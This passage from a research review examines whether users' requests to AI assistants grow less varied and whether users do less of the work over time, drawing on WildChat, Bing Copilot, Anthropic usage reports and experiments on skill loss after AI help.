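| Google | Approval by raters, added up over later turns | Longer, with more questions and kinds of content | Two months |
| Chai | Length, or acceptance of the reply, or both | Longer, most of all when rewarded for length | 30 days |
| Amazon | No change in reward | Longer, with added facts | Six weeks |

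Meta's experiment gives the clearest evidence that a reward can reduce questions, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. But hearts measure approval, and a user can give one to a warm goodbye even if the assistant didn't do what she asked. Cursor's reward is closer to task completion, but its account includes no controlled comparison of how two rewards affect questions.

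None of the six studies reports whether users' requests became more or less varied over months, or whether users did less of the work. Chai followed the same people for 30 days but counted only their messages, regenerated replies and returns. Google kept each user on the same version for two months and logged what they asked. It could have checked whether people who heard more questions in December asked about a wider range of animals in January, but it published only averages for the whole period.

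## Whether users' requests become less varied

Logs of real conversations can show how people's requests change over months, which the live experiments did not report. Researchers have searched such logs in three studies for signs that requests become less varied. Two studies used WildChat, and the third compared WildChat with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant. Their results partly conflict because requests can become less varied in wording, purpose or subject, and each study measures something different.

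### New tasks in familiar words

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users through 139,535 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked only at the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the assistant replies. Their version of the data separates the request in each message from the way of asking. In "Please plan three days in Lisbon", the request is "plan three days in Lisbon", and the way of asking is "Please" followed by a slot that any request could fill.

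To compare these parts, Zhu and colleagues used a network that measures the distance between texts, as in the study of Olmo 3. The distance is 0 for identical texts and grows as they become less similar. The researchers used it to define two measures. *Variation* is the distance from a new message to the most similar of all the user's earlier messages, and *recency* is the average distance to the last few messages. Suppose a traveller has had three sessions, and her new way of asking is 0.20 from the first, 0.05 from the second and 0.15 from the third. Variation is then 0.05, and recency over the last two sessions is 0.10.

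Variation tends to fall even if someone's habits stay the same, because a longer history offers more chances of a close match. Recency does not have this problem, and it also fell, both for requests and for ways of asking. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each user's sessions, the decline almost disappeared. Shuffling leaves the same people in the average at every point, so the decline cannot simply come from erratic users dropping out, and successive messages from the same person did become more alike.

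But people also kept bringing new tasks. To count them, the researchers started a new kind whenever a message was at least 0.125 away from every kind the user already had. They did this for 2,032 core users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days. The averages closely follow two curves:

kinds of request ≈ 0.645 × sessions + 0.898

ways of asking ≈ 1.004 × ln(sessions + 0.768) + 0.450

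| Sessions so far | Kinds of request | Ways of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Over the fifteen sessions from the fifth to the twentieth, users make nearly ten new kinds of request but adopt only about one new way of asking. About two sessions in three therefore include a new kind of request, and this rate doesn't fall.

Successive requests become more alike even though users keep making new kinds of requests at the same rate. One possible explanation is that people first try the assistant on unrelated tasks and then work through related ones. For example, itineraries for Lisbon, Porto and Seville might each count as a new kind of request, but they are more similar to one another than a cover letter is to a poem.

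The exact numbers depend on the threshold. Two different users' ways of asking are on average only about 0.156 apart, so a threshold of 0.125 misses many smaller differences. Zhu and colleagues found that the number of ways of asking levelled off at every threshold they tried, from 0.075 to 0.175, although stricter thresholds gave higher counts. The later part of each curve describes only the minority of users who kept coming back, since half of the core users had no more than 14 sessions.

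Settling on a few phrasings is not necessarily a loss. One user in the data began with "Please" and a full sentence, then tried asking the model to write as a college student, and ended with bare instructions followed by "simple words only" and a word limit, apparently having learned how little they needed to type. People also keep some phrasings for particular purposes. Their requests for emotional support differed most from their other messages, nearly twice as much as randomly chosen groups of their sessions did.

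Users' ways of asking did not become more alike as they gained experience. The distance between different users stayed about the same, while the distance between one user's successive messages fell to between 0.08 and 0.11. If everyone were learning the same prompts from the assistant or the internet, the distance between users should have shrunk as well.

### Early habits and a change of model

People tend to keep using the phrases they try first. Users who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29 per cent of later sessions, compared with 2.5 per cent for everyone else. Across the 13 words and phrases that Zhu and colleagues tested, people who used one early were 5.7 to 49.4 times as likely to use it later as people who did not.

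They interpret this as priming, meaning that the early sessions themselves shape the later ones. The obvious alternative is that some people are simply polite. To account for this, they fitted a regression with a personal baseline for each user, and early use still had a strong effect. However, early use is also a fixed characteristic of each user in this regression, so the baseline can't fully separate people who became polite in their first five sessions from people who were polite all along.

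Users who varied their wording early on also stayed longer. If the wording of one newcomer's requests differs by an average distance of 0.10 over the first five sessions and another's by 0.15, the fitted model predicts that the second will keep using the service for about 1.33 times as many days. Prompting newcomers to rephrase their requests might not keep them, though, because someone with several uses for an assistant has more reason both to vary her wording and to come back.

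Switching models seems to disrupt these habits. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who used GPT-3.5 for more than three sessions and then GPT-4 for more than three. Their ways of asking barely varied over their last few sessions with GPT-3.5. They changed more between those sessions and the first few with GPT-4, by a distance of mostly 0.1 to 0.2, which is about as large as the distance among a typical newcomer's first messages.

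The comparison shows only that people's first GPT-4 messages differed from their earlier GPT-3.5 messages. This does not establish the return to exploration that the researchers describe. A traveller who always wrote "Please plan" to GPT-3.5 and always wrote "Plan" to GPT-4 would produce a similar jump without exploring anything. A better test would compare each user's first GPT-4 messages with one another. The 246 people also chose to try the new model, so they may have been unusually curious.

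Zhu and colleagues suggest that the habits arise because assistants give a plausible reply to almost any message, so a user who gets an acceptable answer to a vague request has no reason to find out whether a better request would have produced a better answer. This explanation is close to the worry about task completion. WildChat has no ratings, so the researchers couldn't tell whether users were satisfied or just unaware that they could have gotten better answers. They also studied only first messages, so they couldn't see whether people explored later in the conversation, when an assistant's questions would have an effect.

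### How far apart users' ideas are

Qiu and colleagues measured the topics of users' messages instead of their wording. They had a language model list the concepts in each WildChat conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and sorted these into a tree. Specific concepts such as "tram ticket" are at the tips, and broader clusters such as transport are nearer the root.

Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If |*T*| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |*B*| the number in that branch, then

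diversity = 1 − log(average of |*T*| / |*B*|) / log |*T*|

In a tree with 10,000 concepts, if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0 and diversity is 1. If the smallest branch shared by each pair has 100 concepts, the ratio is 100 and diversity is 0.5. If every pair consists of identical concepts, diversity is 0.

The formula takes the average before the logarithm, which makes it very sensitive to exact repeats. If 99 per cent of pairs are completely unrelated and 1 per cent are identical, the average ratio is about 101, and diversity is again about 0.5. A single program that sends the same prompt thousands of times could therefore lower the score sharply. For most of their tests, Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same characters as many others and probably came from such programs.

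They then focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 data has a gap of about four months, and the two models may have had different kinds of users and tasks.

The researchers tested whether the trend in diversity changed slope on the day WildChat's site switched to a new model version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in slope suggests that the switch mattered. Requests can still be growing more varied after the slope decreases, for example if diversity had been rising by 0.02 a month and then rose by only 0.005.

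On value-laden concepts, the slope turned down at all three version changes that had enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. To check this, Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures and followed heavy users individually. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 and for the heavy users. "Unclear" means the change could easily be due to chance, and the *p*-value is in brackets.

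| Measure | GPT-3.5, whole period | Slope at GPT-3.5's first update | Slope at its second update | Same heavy users after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-laden | Rose | Down | Down | Unclear (0.07) |
| Lineage, all concepts and messages | Fell | Down | Down | Unclear (0.50) |
| Lineage, all concepts, repeated prompts removed | Rose | Down | Unclear (0.15) | Unclear (0.35) |
| Position in the tree, value-laden | Fell | Down | Unclear (0.41) | Unclear (0.98) |
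| Spread over topics, value-laden | Unclear (0.09) | Down | Unclear (0.06) | Fell |
| Overlap between conversations, value-laden | Rose | Down | Unclear (0.63) | Fell |

The second and third rows use the same formula on all concepts, but only the second includes the repeated prompts. Diversity fell over the year in the second row and rose in the third, so the apparent narrowing came from automated traffic rather than from people running out of things to ask.

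The last column is the most relevant to whether individual users change. It covers the most active 1 per cent of users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure, and adjusts for the individual user, language, time and several other factors. All six estimates point towards less diversity after updates, but only two are statistically significant. The six measures use much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

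Qiu and colleagues also compared users by how much they used the assistant. More use was associated with less diversity among the heaviest users, but with more diversity among lighter users. They suspect that many light users who found the replies unhelpful left early, and that new users who stayed gradually discovered more uses. They call their evidence preliminary and aren't certain why diversity dropped when new versions were introduced.

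### When the population changes and individuals don't

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used data from April to September 2024 to compare changes across all Bing Copilot users with changes in individual users. For the population, they sampled about 1,000 conversations a day. For individuals, they took every conversation from 11,905 users, chosen so that each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, was about equally represented. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most of those they followed would be new users.

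GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each conversation with one of nine purposes and one of thirty subjects. Over six months, messages per conversation rose to about 1.5 times their starting level, as did the average length of users' sentences, a rough measure of complexity. The mix of purposes also changed. The table compares it with the mix in WildChat conversations from March 2023 to August 2024, which were analysed in the same way.

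| Purpose | Copilot, start | Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gather information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Generate text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Find a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Chance that two conversations share a purpose | 41–43% | 29–33% | 21–26% | 35–37% |

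The last row is calculated from the others and is a range because the shares of the remaining five purposes could be split in different ways. By this measure, purposes became more varied in Copilot and less varied in WildChat, where writing tasks came to dominate. A trend in one log therefore may not hold for users elsewhere.

The change in Copilot use came from new users arriving, not from individuals learning to use it differently. People who started later wrote longer sentences from the beginning and used the assistant for different things. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last. The complexity of people's messages rose by only 6 to 10 per cent, and messages per conversation fell among moderately active users, although they were rising in the population.

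The researchers also counted how many different purposes and subjects each person had in each part. Suppose that in the first five of her 20 active days, a traveller looks up opening hours, asks for an itinerary, translates a menu and generates a picture. In the last five, she only looks up facts and asks for itineraries. Her purposes have fallen from four to two. The average falls in Copilot were smaller than hers, about 10 to 30 per cent, but they occurred among light, moderate and heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson describe this as a shift from exploring an assistant's uses to exploiting the ones that work. In WildChat, both counts rose for light and moderate users and didn't clearly change for heavy ones.

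The count depends partly on how many conversations someone has. A person who chooses among four purposes at random will use, on average, about 3.6 of them in eight conversations but only about 3.1 in five, a fall of 15 per cent with no change in her preferences. If Copilot users had fewer conversations per day towards the end, that would explain some of their apparent narrowing.

Averages can also hide people who moved in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. Users differ widely in the range of topics they ask about. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, found that one person's questions fell into four topic clusters, mostly about history and government, while another's fell into more than 20. The study compares users with one another, not with their earlier selves, so it doesn't show how their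 ranges developed.

### Whether the task was finished

To test whether requests become less varied mostly where the assistant does well, researchers need to know which logged conversations succeeded. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini label the task in each conversation as completed, partly completed or not completed, and then checked how well people agree on these labels.

The two researchers independently labelled 300 WildChat conversations, leaving out any that were not in English. They chose the same label 62 per cent of the time, but both used "completed" so often that they would have agreed on about 49 per cent by chance, so κ was only 0.25. In more than half of their disagreements, one labelled the conversation completed and the other labelled it not completed at all. Many of these conversations had no definite task. If someone writes "Hi" and the assistant asks how it can help, it's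 unclear whether there was anything to complete.

The model's labels agreed about as poorly with the two people's labels (κ = 0.29 and 0.12). In ordinary traffic, where completed conversations are far more common than in this sample, the model's labels would match one person's about 72 per cent of the time and the other's about 81 per cent. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that the label mainly measures how concrete a request is.

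This affects how to interpret another of their results, that Copilot's more active users had more completed conversations from the start. Those users may have got better answers, or they may have asked for things that are easier to recognise as finished. It is easier to tell whether "Plan three days in Lisbon" has been completed than "Where should I go in May?" A study that used these labels to link success with less varied requests would therefore risk comparing concrete requests with open ones.

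### Who talks to WildChat

WildChat gave people free access to GPT models if they agreed to share their conversations. Users reached it through Hugging Face, a website used mainly by people who build AI systems. Hicke and Tomlinson found that, among light users, 14.5 per cent of WildChat conversations were about programming and 21.6 per cent about creative writing, compared with 5.1 and 3.5 per cent in Copilot. Travel made up 0.6 per cent of conversations in WildChat and 3.2 per cent in Copilot. These differences are hard to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' description of WildChat as free of self-selection bias.

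Overall, WildChat's users were most like Copilot's heaviest users. Their habits hardly differed between light and heavy use, perhaps partly because most of them were already experienced with such tools. They may also have had less left to discover, so their logs might not show how a complete beginner learns to use an assistant.

The collection contains many messages that nobody typed into a chat. In its largest version, which covers conversations up to July 2025, 39 per cent of conversations begin with a repeated template. The most common template sets up a playful character for a group chat in an online game, and another is used to generate prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Most of the largest bursts of templated messages came after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left that period out. They report that removing the remaining templates made little difference to their trends,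 whereas removing templates reversed one of the trends in Qiu and colleagues' analysis.

WildChat also identifies people by hashed IP address. A family or a university may share one address, and a person may have several. If more people start using a shared address, one user will seem to take up new topics. If someone gets a new address, their history ends and they are counted as a new user, but with established habits. Both errors could affect the linear growth in kinds of request that Zhu and colleagues found. Copilot's data combine account logins with browser cookies, which should track people more reliably.

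### More recent evidence of broader use

The study that most directly contradicts the idea of narrowing is *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). It follows the topics of individual participants in a dataset called InVivoGPT, using Shannon diversity, which rises with the number of topics and with how evenly a person divides conversations among them:

diversity = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of conversations on one topic, and the sum runs over all topics. A user who asks only about programming scores 0. A user who divides her conversations equally among programming, health, cooking and travel scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If three quarters of her conversations are about programming and the rest are divided equally among the other three topics, she scores 0.84.

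The participants' requests became steadily more varied, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o. The study suggests that someone who uses ChatGPT for many parts of life may have come to depend on it and trust it more. Greater variety therefore isn't necessarily good, because a person who brings every decision to the same assistant asks it about more things but may be consulting fewer friends, books and experts about them.

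Other recent studies also find that use is broadening, but they mostly describe populations rather than individual users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that Australian WildChat users increasingly had personal and reflective conversations alongside practical ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, finds that in a large and growing share of conversations, people express themselves instead of asking for information or a finished piece of work.

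A change in topics can also change how long conversations last. In the Australian data, conversations about tutoring or health averaged 3.13 turns and those about translation averaged 1.35, so a shift towards health advice would by itself lengthen the average conversation.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) measures variety by the share of Claude use that goes to the most common tasks. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks* reports that the ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of traffic on Claude's website in November 2025 and 19 per cent in February 2026. Part of the drop came from coding work moving to automated systems that connect to Claude directly, which makes the mix on the website more varied even if no one takes up a new kind of task. Later adopters also brought more everyday questions, such as how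 to maintain a home.

Anthropic also finds that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and get more successful replies. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, the difference in success remains after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. But this compares people who have used Claude for six months or more with newer users, and doesn't follow the same people over time. In Copilot, people who became heavy users already differed from the others in their earliest conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson note that the trends in the large 2025 study of ChatGPT use by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues also describe the population rather than changes in individuals.

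### Narrower on one measure, broader on another

One person's log can show several of these results at once. Suppose a traveller's first four messages politely ask for an itinerary, a menu translation, a picture of a tram and the date of a festival, each worded differently. Her next four are just "3 days Porto", "3 days Seville", "3 days Ghent" and "3 days Oslo".

Her wording now follows one pattern, and her purposes and subjects have narrowed from several to one. But each city is new, and if the distances are large enough, Zhu and colleagues would count four more kinds of request. Lineage diversity would probably fall, because cities are close together in a tree of concepts. If other people then start using the assistant for poetry and tax advice, the population's requests become more varied while hers stay the same.

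The evidence is strongest for habits in wording, since that finding still holds when the researchers shuffle the sessions. It comes only from WildChat, but Copilot users' other habits were similarly stable. The evidence that users' purposes and subjects become narrower is weaker. They narrowed in Copilot but broadened among WildChat's light and moderate users, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* also found a broader range of topics. The diversity of value-laden ideas plausibly fell for GPT-4, but this result depends on the model, the measure and how repeated prompts are treated.

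New models don't have a consistent effect either. People's wording changed when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* covered more topics after the release of GPT-4o. But Qiu and colleagues found that the trend in concept diversity turned downward when new versions were introduced. Those were updates within the same family of models, made behind the scenes on WildChat's site, so users may not have noticed them. Moving to GPT-4, however, was a deliberate choice, and the release of GPT-4o was publicised. People who know a model is new have a reason to retry requests that failed before.

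The rise after GPT-4o also fits the rival explanation that people had narrowed their requests because the assistant failed at some of them. However, a new model may differ in price, speed and features as well as ability, and any of these could encourage people to use it for more things.

None of the log studies compares assistants trained on different rewards. The three main ones also use conversations from 2023 and 2024, when assistants were less capable and did much less on their own. A traveller using a current agent might write one line and have it compare flights, choose a hotel and plan the itinerary. Her log would contain one request where an older log might contain several, so a count of her messages would show less variety even if she had asked for just as much.

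## Whether users do less of the work

After an agent picks a traveller's flights and hotel, the log doesn't show whether she compares them with alternatives or pays without looking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the same problem for skills. Logs record people's tasks and the assistant's output, but not whether people get better at doing those tasks alone. Fan claims only that current measurements can't show whether AI has eroded skills across the population.

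### Three kinds of effort

Writing and specifying, thinking, and checking and revising each need a different kind of evidence.

| Effort | In the Lisbon example | What a log shows | A better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and specifying | Giving dates, budget and who is travelling | Nearly all of it | Counting the details a user supplies |
| Thinking | Working out that she would prefer Porto | Only what she types | A task she does without the assistant |
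| Checking and revising | Looking up when the museum opens | Corrections she asks for, but no checks made elsewhere | Planting an error and seeing whether she notices |

Message length measures only the first kind of work, and measures it poorly. A traveller who types "3 days Porto" may have learned that the assistant needs no more detail, may write this way out of habit, or may not care which plan she gets. A long message is also weak evidence of work, since she may have pasted it from a website.

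Skilled users can also get more done with each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from around 235,000 people. A language model rated how expert each user seemed at the task. Each prompt led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. One example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce. She may send fewer messages than a novice because she did more of the thinking before she typed.

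Part of the difference may arise because the model used precise instructions as a sign of expertise, and such instructions also let an agent work for longer. But the difference held among sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, so experts were not simply choosing bigger tasks.

### Delegation rose, then fell

Anthropic has tracked how people divide work with Claude since January 2025. It uses a version of Claude to sort conversations into five types. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Anthropic counts these conversations as automation, along with *feedback loops*, such as when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. It counts the other three types as augmentation. In these, the user refines a piece of work with Claude, asks it to check something, or asks it to explain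 something.

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports these shares for Anthropic's chat website. The August figures for the two groups are calculated from the changes it reports.

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| All augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

By August, directive conversations, in which users leave more of the work to Claude, had become more common. Three months later, more than half of that increase had reversed. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory of past conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more, but it still thinks the longer trend is towards automation.

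In the March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly again by February. This may be partly because coding work moved from the chat website to Claude Code, where people delegate more.

How much of the work users do seems to depend heavily on the product. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single prompt. Claude Code also had more freedom to make decisions than Claude had in chat, by an average of 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 5. About two thirds of this gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from differences in what they were producing. Among conversations that used the same model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points.

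Users can therefore contribute much less even if the model and the reward used to train it stay the same. But counting prompts may understate a user's work. Someone who sends a coding tool a single prompt to write a blog post may also point it to a folder of notes that took her a week to write.

*Learning curves* found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier delegated less than newer users. They gave fewer directive instructions and refined their work with Claude more often. One would expect the opposite if people gradually stopped contributing because they received finished answers. But this result, like the higher success rate of longer-term users, comes from comparing different people, and the longer-term group leaves out those who gave up on Claude. In Copilot, moderately active users did come to send fewer messages per conversation.

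Anthropic measures its own product in all these reports and has a commercial interest in showing that people stay involved. It also relies on Claude to classify the conversations, and privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading most of them.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Coding agents leave a better record of users' decisions than chats do. In the study of expertise, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and who made them. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. This count may miss decisions that nobody mentioned. If an agent books a hotel near the airport without bringing up location, the transcript may not show that there was a choice.

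Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how users supervise Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts to when it stops.

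Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions one at a time, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate could also rise if turns got longer. Suppose a user has a constant chance of interrupting each action and interrupts 5 per cent of turns. If her turns come to contain twice as many actions, she will interrupt 1 − 0.95², or just under 10 per cent, of them without watching any more closely. Expert prompts set off more than twice as many actions as novice ones, so turns could plausibly double in length as users gain experience, although expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the tool.

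The most experienced users in the data also used the coding agent unusually often. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent this heavily may have wanted to approve fewer actions themselves from the start.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14 per cent, users took work back, either because they had enough help to continue alone or because they wanted to take the next step themselves.

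Users also don't always check the actions they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they think harder about the plan than about each step. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic check of each action the default for most individual and team accounts, so the February figures predate this change.

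People may also intervene less because they have less to fix. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The doubling is uncertain because Claude itself judged how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

### Less questioning of work that looks finished

A reply that looks finished may discourage users from checking it. In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for this effect in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. A classifier marked whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, such as stating a goal, checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

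About 12 per cent of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table shows the differences in users' behaviour between these conversations and the rest, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several messages | +9.7 |
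| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People who wanted an artifact put more effort into specifying and revising it and less into questioning it, so the results don't show an overall fall in effort. Anthropic suggests that users may question the work less because it looks finished. They may also care less about facts when designing a web page, or they may check the result in ways the log doesn't record, such as running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give people the same content as a polished document and as rough notes, then compare how many errors they find in each.

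In the whole sample, 85.7 per cent of conversations involved refining earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. However, Anthropic only included conversations with several exchanges. This excludes the kind of user the concern is about, such as a traveller who sends one line, takes the itinerary and leaves.

Conversations in which people refined the work were also 5.6 times as likely to include a question about Claude's reasoning. But longer conversations give users more chances to ask such a question, and the classifier counts any conversation that contains at least one, so this correlation doesn't show that persuading people to continue a conversation would make them more critical.

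### What happens when the help disappears

Experiments, unlike logs, can test people without the assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some participants an AI to help with a series of problems, then removed it without warning. The participants were U.S. adults recruited online and paid a fixed amount regardless of their answers.

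In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to ones with three steps. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could get the result just by typing "answer?". The other group worked alone. Everyone then did three more problems without help, and could skip any problem without penalty. In the second experiment, 667 people took a short test of their ability, then followed the same procedure with 11 practice problems.

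| | With AI earlier | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: solved | 57% | 74% |
| First experiment: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second experiment: skipped | 10% | 7% |

The large gaps in the first experiment are unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems. These exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, since someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying GPT-5's answers. If everyone excluded would have failed all three final problems, which is the worst case, the two groups would have solved about 54 and 55 per cent of them, leaving almost no gap.

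The second experiment fixed this by using the initial test to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, 12 and 13 per cent. The difference in problems solved was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The evidence that a few minutes of AI help lowers later performance is therefore better than the evidence that it makes people give up, although Liu and colleagues report both effects across their three experiments, the third of which used reading comprehension.

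Lost practice could explain the lower performance, since the people without AI solved the practice problems themselves while many of the others copied answers. Annoyance at losing a useful tool could also contribute. In the second experiment, the group without AI also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen. The final test had three problems and came immediately after practice, so it doesn't show what happens after a night's sleep or a year of daily use. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Barcaui that found lasting harm among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

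### Answers compared with hints

Changing how an assistant replies might solve the problem if finished answers are what lower later performance, but it won't if AI help in general does. After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants who had AI how they had mainly used it. The last column shows the change from the initial test in the share of problems they solved, in percentage points.

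| Main use of the AI | People | Solved | Skipped | Change in solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 |
| Hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 |

People who asked the AI for hints did about as well as those who had no AI. If those who asked for answers had done equally well, the whole AI group would have solved about 78 per cent of the problems, and there would have been no harm. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have cared more about learning fractions. The four groups had done about equally well on the initial test, though it had only three easy problems.

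Such a comparison can be misleading. People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for people who had no AI. The non-users can't have learned anything from the AI, so they were probably more able or more motivated in some way that the initial test missed.

Random assignment allows a fairer estimate of the effect of using the AI at all. About 12 per cent of the group without AI would presumably have ignored it too if they had been given it. If those people also solved 89 per cent, the rest of their group solved about 75 per cent, while participants who used the AI solved 68 per cent. Using it therefore lowered the solve rate by about 7 points on average. This method can't separate the effect of asking for answers from that of asking for hints, because nobody knows which members of the group without AI would have asked for which.

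Experiments that assign the style of help give a cleaner comparison. In one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised by Liu and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor, which supported students step by step, reduced this harm but did not remove it. This is direct evidence that finished answers can do more damage than guided help, though it applies to students practising a skill, who are supposed to do the work themselves.

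### Chores and skills

Many users do not want to practise. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 per cent in October 2025 to 19 per cent in April 2026. The fall spared users a chore if the code broke less often, but it would be bad news if users had stopped checking for faults.

The same request can be a chore for one person and practice for another. A tourist who has a menu translated only needs to know what it says, but someone learning Portuguese loses a chance to practise. This loss should matter most in coursework, which fell from 19 per cent of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 to 12 per cent in February 2026, partly because some students were on holiday. These shares are only a rough guide to how often users lose useful practice, since people also learn at work and some coursework teaches nothing worth knowing.

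Even the fraction problems may have felt like a chore, because participants earned nothing extra for a correct answer and few adults need to multiply fractions by hand. Both groups had the same incentives, so this can't explain the difference between them, but the people who skipped a problem might have persisted with something they cared about.

Users who delegate more don't report learning less. Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026, and the June report linked about 9,700 respondents' answers to samples of their sessions. Of these respondents, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI, and this share was about the same however much they delegated. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode even in people who report learning more. The survey also left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period, and it doesn't show what respondents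 could do without Claude.

Fan proposes combining the strengths of the two kinds of study. Users would agree to share their logs and take separate tests of what they can do without the AI, while researchers varied whether it gave them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own work. This could show whether the type of help changes users' abilities over months of ordinary use. To isolate the effect of rewarding assistants for completing tasks, researchers would also need to compare assistants trained with and without that reward.

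In the fraction experiments, the reward used to train GPT-5 probably mattered less than what participants typed, since they could get either an answer or a hint by asking for it. Training has more influence when someone pastes in a problem without saying what kind of help they want, which seems to be the usual situation. In *The AI Fluency Index*, users told Claude how to interact with them in only 30 per cent of conversations, so in the rest Claude's default determined whether they got an answer, a hint or a question.

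## Separating changes in users from changes in who stays

An assistant's average user can change even if no individual user does. Suppose 100 travellers try an assistant. Half write detailed requests averaging 40 words and half write short ones averaging 10, so the average is 25 words. The assistant handles detailed requests badly, and by the third month 40 of the people who write them have left, along with 10 of those who write short ones. The 50 who remain write exactly as they did at the start, but the average is now 16 words.

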